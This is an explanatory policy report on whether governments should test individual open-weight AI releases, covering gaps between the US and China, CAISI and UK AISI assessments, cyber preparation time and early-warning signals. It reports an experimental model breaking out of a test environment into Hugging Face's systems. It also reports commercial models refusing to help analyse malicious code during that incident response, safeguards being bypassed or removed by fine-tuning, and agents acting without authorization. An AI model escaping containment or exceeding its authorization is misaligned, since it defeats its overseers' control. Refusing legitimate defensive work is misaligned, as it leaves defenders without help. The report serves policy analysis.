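# Should governments track individual open-weight AI releases that narrow the gap between countries?

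## Open-weight models and the gap between countries

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others use the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. The difference matters for national security because publishing a model's weights can give new capabilities to people in many countries, including countries that could not have afforded to train the model. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came mostly from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States, and a US government testing centre had begun evaluating notable Chinese releases individually. People disagree about whether governments should do this routinely. Much of the disagreement is about what a company gives away when it publishes weights, and which gap people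 mean when they say a release has narrowed the gap between countries.

### What a company gives away

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. The developer sets them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, until the outputs are useful. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models that the weights determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weight files and a large enough computer can run the model.

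An open-weight release provides less than open source in the strict sense. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Such releases are rare among leading models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore test what an open-weight model does, but they usually cannot look up what it was trained on.

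Most releases also come with a licence. Some licences allow nearly any use, while others add conditions. For example, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to Kimi K3 once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. The terms may restrain a cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are unlikely to restrain a criminal group or a foreign military.

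Hardware is a more serious limit. Moonshot AI's download page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the strongest open-weight model of December 2026 at 2.8 trillion parameters, with an 8-bit tag. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so loading the model takes twenty of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the model needs three servers, which leaves some memory for running it. Users can shrink the files by quantization, which means storing each number less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would barely fit on ten chips.

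Moonshot built Kimi K3, the previous version, as a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a fraction of the weights to produce each word. This saves computation but not much memory, since the next word may use different weights. A hobbyist with a gaming computer therefore cannot run such a model at a useful speed, but a university, a mid-sized company or a government ministry can, and anyone with a budget can rent the machines by the hour. Training a comparable model from scratch would cost far more, and users of a released model avoid that expense.

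### Why nobody can recall a release

When the developer of a closed model finds a problem, it can patch the model, cut off a customer or withdraw the service. A developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this to the copies that others hold. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a model's page, but people who have already downloaded the files can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

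The developer also can no longer see what users do or control the safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Users can remove these by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that needs far less money and skill than the original training. People also bypass the safeguards on closed models, using cleverly written prompts. NTIA judged only that open weights have significantly fewer protections overall.

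The same report notes, however, that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, and a government can send a data-centre operator a legal demand. This matters more now that models are larger. A takedown order might reduce the use of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters more than the use of one that fits on a laptop, but only where the order has force. The files would still survive elsewhere.

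For these reasons, the upload date matters more than the launch date, and the two often differ. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, outsiders could query the model but not download it, and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights.

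### Two gaps

A capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two groups of models. People discussing "the gap" in AI tend to conflate two such gaps. The gap between countries is the difference between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whether open or closed. The gap between open and closed models is the difference between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, regardless of country.

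In 2026 the same two models usually defined both the gap between open and closed models and the gap between countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores as of 3 December on an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. Claude Fable 5.2, closed and American, led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, open and Chinese, had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. The gap between open and closed models was thus 31 points, and so was the gap between the United States and China, provided that no closed Chinese model scored above Kimi. That seems a safe assumption, because when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) ranked it third in the world on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind two closed American models. Analysts often convert such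 a gap into a lag, the number of months since the leading group scored what the trailing group scores now. Raschka put Kimi's lag at about three months.

One gap can easily change without the other. During those twelve days in October and November, Kimi K3.1 Pro counted towards China's position but not towards that of open models. If Ergo had scored 350, the gap between open and closed models would have shrunk from 31 points to 18, while the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model would have stayed the same.

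However, Chinese companies can download Ergo too. What a country's developers have built differs from what its people can use, and an open release changes the second everywhere at once. American releases have already helped China, though Washington now worries about Chinese ones. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), many Chinese labs built their early models on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. An agency that watched only Chinese developers would have missed Llama's part in China's progress. Likewise, when Moonshot publishes weights, Americans get them too. People in countries with no comparable model of their own gain the most.

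Chinese official media emphasise this last point. Xinhua argues that the gap to close is the one between rich and poor countries, and that Western companies' closed approach leaves the benefits and risks of AI with a few firms and nations. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Both are state outlets promoting national champions, but the example is real, and their bias does not make the model less useful.

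The gaps came to overlap largely for commercial reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese labs release weights to gain standing among researchers and to build a community of developers around their models, and that each successful open release put pressure on rivals to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent advocate of closed models, followed in June 2025. In their account, Chinese government support helped but was not the only cause. The leading American companies had more to lose by giving models away. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depend on the most capable models staying scarce. A change of strategy at one or two companies could end the overlap.

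### Who watches

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, and NIST announced that it would stay within the agency and act as the industry's main point of contact with the government. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, judged that the centre had dropped the word "safety" but kept more or less the same job. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its tasks, which include developing and running evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

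The centre changed its name a second time in the autumn of 2026. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October the centre was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". Most of the centre's published evaluations carry the older name, CAISI. NIST's news list for the centre includes assessments of several DeepSeek models, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

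Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also originally had "safety" in its name. It has worked with the American centre since before that centre became CAISI.

The intelligence agencies publish much less. In October, the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined CAISI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing guidance (NSA, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers AI agents that act without authorization while companies train or test them. The joint guidance is evidence that CAISI and the NSA work together, but not that they do so on foreign releases.

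Private trackers supply much of the public evidence on both gaps, though none of the four described here has a duty to warn anyone. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combined 39 tests into a single scale as of late 2025, and Artificial Analysis maintains indexes of its own. Hugging Face counts downloads, and OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, reports how much traffic each model gets.

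### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek drew governments' attention in January 2025 when it released R1. Investors' reaction caused the American chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock-market history. Specialists had been following DeepSeek for some time, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, but R1 surprised people in the wider American debate. Most of the dates below up to August 2026 come from Lambert's lecture, and the rest come from company announcements, press reports and NIST's list.

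| Date | Open-weight release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba, China |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1; Ernie 4.5 | MiniMax, China; Baidu, China |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2; GLM-4.5 | Moonshot AI, China; Z.ai, China |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI, United States |
| February 2026 | GLM-5; Qwen3.5 | Z.ai, China; Alibaba, China |
| By April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
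| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |
| By October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; Mistral Large 4 | DeepSeek, China; Mistral AI, France |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon, United States |

Nearly all the top open-weight models at the end of 2025 came from Chinese labs. On a popular leaderboard where users vote on answers, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese labs above gpt-oss, the highest-ranked American open-weight model. They warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain such a broad lead.

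The autumn of 2026 was more mixed. In late October, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, three weeks of extra training before release had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Further training of an existing model, known as post-training, can improve its abilities without developers having to build a new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within a week. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), a longer Chinese version of its article on open models, mentions two other new models, Tencent's Hy4 and Meituan's LongCat-2.5, and says that in June Meituan had released a trillion-parameter model that it trained and ran on Chinese chips.

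*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese draft rule that would require approval before frontier models are exported, though open-source technology would apparently be approved automatically. It also describes an American order that bars DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement.

The most recent comparison of open and closed models came with Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December, and the result depends heavily on the test. Amazon (2026) reports the share of tasks each model solved at the first attempt. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of two current closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 71. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead, solving 67.9 percent to Kimi's 35.7 and Ergo's 21.3. Amazon also used software tasks from its own business that it had kept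 out of the training data, so that no model could have learned the answers from it. On these, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon chose those tasks and built Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on them deserves some suspicion. Ergo's 20-point deficit to Opus 5.5 is easier to believe, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it.

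## The case for and against tracking individual releases

### When a release narrows a gap

Suppose a single number could measure a country's AI capability, and countries A, B and C score 100, 80 and 50. B then publishes its best model. People in C can download it, so C's score rises to 80, the same as B's, and the gap between A and C falls from 50 to 20. The gap between A and B stays at 20, because B already had the model.

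Suppose instead that A publishes a model worth 90 and keeps its best one private. B rises from 80 to 90, which cuts its gap with A from 20 to 10, and C also rises to 90. In both cases, each country ends up with the better of the published model and what it could use before. Neither release changes what the three countries' developers have built.

B's release mainly gives an agency in A information about B, though it also makes C stronger. If A's analysts had put B at 70, they will now revise their estimate of the gap from 30 to 20, even though the release did not make B any stronger. A release by A does bring B closer.

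What a country could use before includes everything that anyone has already published. If people in C were already running a model worth 75, B's release would lift them by only 5. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) builds the same condition into its definition of marginal risk, which covers only what a future release would add to the weights already in circulation. By this reckoning Amazon's Ergo raised no country's level in December 2026, because the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost a month. (On Amazon's own software tasks, where Ergo did better than Kimi, it may have.)

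The arithmetic doesn't show that a narrower gap is bad. Chinese official media present C's gain as the purpose of publishing, and a government in C would presumably agree.

The arithmetic is incomplete because C reaches 80 only if it has the computers to run the model and people who know how to use it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace a supplier's fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. C might therefore spend a year at 60 or 70 before it reaches 80.

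Other omissions work in the opposite direction. A country can also build on a published model, as Chinese labs did with Llama. NTIA noted that companies that build on open models can spend the savings on products and staff. If A publishes its 90, B may reach 95 sooner, so the gap would continue to shrink after the release. Armed forces can also run a published model offline. NTIA listed possible military uses from target recognition to drone swarms, but concluded that nobody knew how much open models add to a rival's military research.

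Finally, the size of the gap depends on which capability is measured. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed American model from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber skills, the area that worries security agencies most.

### Preparation time

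The most concrete argument for tracking comes from cyber defence. A new ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can choose who has access. Defenders with access can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Some months later, an open-weight model has the same ability. Users can remove its safeguards, so anyone can use it to look for the flaws that remain. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time". In July 2026 the institute estimated it at four to seven months.

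In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, the researchers judged that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. However, CAISI had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

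The figure of 10,000 counts flaws that defenders found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the condition exact in a mathematical model of release decisions. A head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the weights become public, and also before a capable adversary gets an equivalent by another route, such as theft or a foreign release. Commey treats both the defenders' deployment and the adversary's acquisition as random events that happen at constant rates, μ and λ. If the weights become public after a time τ, the chance that the defenders finish first is

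μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 per year, so the adversary needs a little over a year on average. If the window is five months and deployment takes an average of eight months, a figure chosen for illustration, the defenders succeed 39 percent of the time. Doubling the window to ten months raises their chance to 53 percent, while halving the deployment time to four months raises it to 61 percent. With these numbers, patching twice as fast helps the defenders more than doubling the window.

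Monitoring can give defenders an estimate of how long they have and a warning when that time is up, but it cannot give them more time or install a patch. The warning requires testing the actual model. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, which is a noticeable part of a five-month window. Attackers could have been using the model since the first day.

### Evidence for policy

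The idea that the US government should watch this lag predates the worry about Chinese models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights. The department's NTIA received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It weighed three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, recommending that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and be ready to act, but not restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also admitted that the government as yet lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

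NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best if imposed before any open-weight model has the capability in question, so the lag is roughly how long officials have to decide. The leading closed models are an early indicator of what open models will probably be able to do within months or years.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, according to a note in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the lag was shrinking, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only eight to ten months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general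 estimate was possible. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, said that progress depended on funding from a few rich backers, who could withdraw it at any time.

NTIA also wanted officials to decide in advance which indicators, thresholds and possible responses to use for each risk. In its example, experts would ask how much training a person needs to make a certain weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Without a scheme that links test results to decisions, an agency can publish assessments for years and nobody has to act on them.

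In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee issued a joint report on Chinese AI models. In its foreword, the committee chairmen cite the case of Huawei as an argument for acting on AI now. The House intelligence committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The case is a weaker argument for more monitoring, since the response came late despite an early warning.

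### Avoiding surprise

In 2024, NTIA's main geopolitical concern was the case in which A publishes. It judged many American open models more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere, and worried that rivals could use the American models to get around US chip controls. DeepSeek's R1 shifted attention to China's own progress. On 23 May 2025, the House China Committee (2025) announced that its chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had written to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. They wanted the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help the country predict and prepare for Chinese AI progress and "avoid strategic surprise".

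The letter proposed four kinds of work:

- assessing the security-relevant capabilities and vulnerabilities of the most advanced Chinese models
- benchmarking Chinese models against American ones
- helping companies prevent the theft of their technology
- preparing strategies for possible developments in the competition between the two countries

Assessment and benchmarking require testing particular models, and CAISI has since done a good deal of both. The other two tasks depend at least as much on intelligence and on cooperation with companies as on testing.

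Testing releases is of limited use for prediction, because outsiders can test a model only after it is finished. But specialists already knew about DeepSeek before it released R1. If an official had been assigned to test the company's earlier models and brief political leaders on them, R1 might have been less of a shock to Washington, even if the official hadn't predicted it.

### Four objections

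One objection to tracking is that the weights are already out by the time an agency has a result. This is close to decisive if the goal is to stop a model from spreading, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release at the right chokepoints. The objection matters much less for defenders, who need to know what attackers can now do whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Testers can also sometimes start before the weights are out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot launched as a service on 16 July, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to release the weights. Such a gap is long enough for a quick test and a warning, but the developer decides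 whether to leave one before release.

A harder problem is that a country's best model may be unpublished. If B publishes a model that scores 80 and keeps one that scores 95, analysts in A know only that B has at least 80. That minimum could become misleading if B's developers stopped publishing their best work, because the change of policy would look like a slowdown in research to outsiders. The release is still good evidence about third countries, since analysts know exactly what C has gained from it.

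It is unclear whether China will make that change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected Beijing to force a more closed approach since R1, but that open releases have continued. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, and then for risk awareness, security and "controllability". Webster traces this pairing to Xi's 2014 declaration that development and security depend on each other, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An agency that relied only on published weights would have trouble noticing such a restriction.

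Benchmark scores do not measure military power, as some critics point out. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A model's usefulness also depends on the software around it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in this "harness", which lets a model run code and act by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the example of a break-in at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source attack-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A test of the model alone might have understated what the model and tool could do together.

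That is a reason to test models together with such tools and to be cautious about what the scores mean for a war, but it is a weak reason not to test at all. Finding a flaw in a program is nearly the same task in a test and in an attack, so cyber scores are probably a better guide to real harm than, for example, general knowledge scores are to the strength of an army.

The remaining worry is that once officials have a list of worrying models, someone will propose banning them, and domestic developers may bear the burden. NTIA conceded that monitoring imposes costs on companies, especially small ones. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities.

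Facts about particular releases can also count against a restriction. In Commey's model, withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. At the baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 39 percent of these adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still be without one, so immediate release would help the defenders more. But it would also give nearly the full capability to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it. The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies that Commey compares comes out best under some of them. Officials who want to know which case applies have to test other releases to find out what substitutes exist.

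A list that recorded only dangers would also be misleading. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Publishing defensive uses like this alongside the threats would make the list more balanced. The list would still make restriction easier, because a government that wants to ban models has to identify them first. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rules that govern the list, not on the quality of the testing.

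### Trends, developers or computing power

An agency could avoid much of this work by tracking something broader, most obviously trends. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. A figure like this is good enough for planning but less useful for noticing that a particular ability has become public. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the same model as proof that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lag in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, since the first is an average over many tasks and the second concerns a specific dangerous skill. UK AISI had warned in July that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps by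 closed ones. Someone would also still have to test individual models, because trend lines are built from those results.

Watching developers may give earlier warning than tracking releases, since companies hire, raise money and announce plans before they publish. The number of developers to watch is manageable. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. But a list of known companies would miss newcomers, and one limited to Chinese companies would also miss Meta, Mistral and Amazon. Governments can also know a developer without knowing what its next model can do. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, when it published GLM-5.3.

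One advantage of tracking computing power is that officials can sometimes estimate it before a model exists. NTIA thought the amount used in training was a reasonable first filter, but warned that any numerical threshold goes out of date as methods improve. The government's definition of a model of concern required tens of billions of parameters, yet Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests. More recently, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the entire improvement to post-training. An agency that counted parameters or new base models would have recorded no change.

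Which of these an agency should track depends on the decision it has to make.

| Decision | Facts it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Warning defenders that a certain attack ability is now public | Tests of the release |
| Allowing a certain model on government systems | Tests of the release and of products built on it |
| Restricting an American model when a foreign one may be comparable | Tests of both models side by side |
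| Setting deadlines for upgrading old software | The trend in the lag between closed and open models |
| Choosing companies to sanction or negotiate with | Information about developers |
| Setting limits on chip exports | Computing power and trends |

Even for decisions that need release-level facts, an agency does not have to test every release. Most releases fall below the best open-weight model already available and so raise no country's level. For its July comparison, UK AISI tested two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because each was a candidate to lead the open-weight field in cyber skills when it came out. The main exception among weaker models is one that runs on much cheaper hardware. In the three-country example, suppose B's model, worth 80, is already public but few people in C have the machines to run it. A new model worth 70 that runs on an ordinary computer would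 then do more for C than B's model did.

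## Spotting an important release early

CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. *Red Lines*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, would have the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a summary that the Chinese site Huxiu ran with a translation (虎嗅网, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). An agency could meet that deadline only if it had picked the model and reserved the computers before the weights came out, so it would have to guess which releases will matter from the information available beforehand.

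### Computing power and chips

Hardware gives the earliest sign of an important release, because companies order chips and build data centres a year or more before anyone can download the resulting model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending on that scale shows who can afford to compete, but not what the next model will be able to do.

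Lawmakers have mostly relied on a narrower measure, the amount of arithmetic used to train a single model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. This approach made sense when the EU drafted its act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then used 90 to 99 percent of the total FLOP, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a stronger model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for such thresholds but also recommended updating them and combining them with other measures.

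The link has since weakened, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it cannot measure what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

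机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, gives figures that show the size of that omission. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. An agency that chose models by the strength of their pretraining would have tested GPT-4.5 rather than o3.

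Training compute is a worse guide than loss, which at least reflects better data and better designs. Kaplan thinks improved algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair reading, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still miss the others.

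Anthropic proposes a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said that the company has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June, and that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. A lower threshold probably won't help for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need a tenth as much in about 15 months, so it will fall below the new threshold too. The lower threshold also covers many models of no special interest. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that a threshold of this kind would cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

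Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024. Around that time, leading labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing also fits Kaplan's account, though it does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration.

Hardware still matters. Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total computing power is therefore a reasonable guide to which companies to watch, even though the cost of one training run is a poor guide to which model to test. But chip counts can mislead too. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers facing chip controls put more effort into efficient designs, so a shortage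 can delay a company less than its chip count suggests. An analyst who counted only American chips would also have missed Meituan's model, which the company trained on Chinese chips.

### Money, papers and policy

A company's funding can become visible some months before a major release. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, five months before it released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 after doubling every year since 2022, and that it was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. These facts indicate that Z.ai could afford a bigger effort. Its share price is less useful. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion by mid-July, but GLM-5.2 was already out by then, so some of the rise was probably a reaction to the company's models. Private companies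 disclose much less. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, estimates of DeepSeek's value in late 2025 ranged from $1 billion to $150 billion, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

Technical papers can reveal a method months before a company uses it to build its main model. The report on the main model usually comes too late to give early warning. After launch, DeepSeek took two days to publish its R1 report, Z.ai about a week and a half for GLM-4.5, Alibaba two weeks for Qwen3, and Moonshot two and a half weeks for Kimi K2. An agency has to read the earlier papers on components, such as a cheaper design or a new training technique, and judge which will work at full scale. Most won't, and a company has some reason to keep quiet about the ones that do. Closed-model companies sometimes also get a private hint when bulk queries suggest that a rival is distilling their model.

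Government policy can help analysts predict the direction of a country's AI development, but rarely the date of a release. Meinhardt and colleagues trace Beijing's support for open-source AI to its 2017 national AI plan, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". An analyst could infer from these policies that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights, but not which release would be important.

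Predictions of a policy change have done worse. In early July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that new regulation might be imminent. An agency that relaxed its tracking then would have missed Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The last few weeks

A hosted version is the first signal that testers can examine directly. For Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, the weights were expected roughly eleven days to two weeks after a launch or announcement, which is enough time for some useful work. Within about a day of Kimi K3's launch, Epoch AI had preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

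A hosted version can mislead because the weights may never follow. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for the hosted service and the open weights, which ChinaTechNews describes in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that trails the best open one in an area is rated L1 there, the lowest level, and can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open one is rated L2, and DeepSeek must test it without guardrails, mitigate the risks and get its ethics committee's approval before publishing the weights. A model that reaches the level of leading closed models in any area is rated L3, and DeepSeek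 publishes it only if the company's analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

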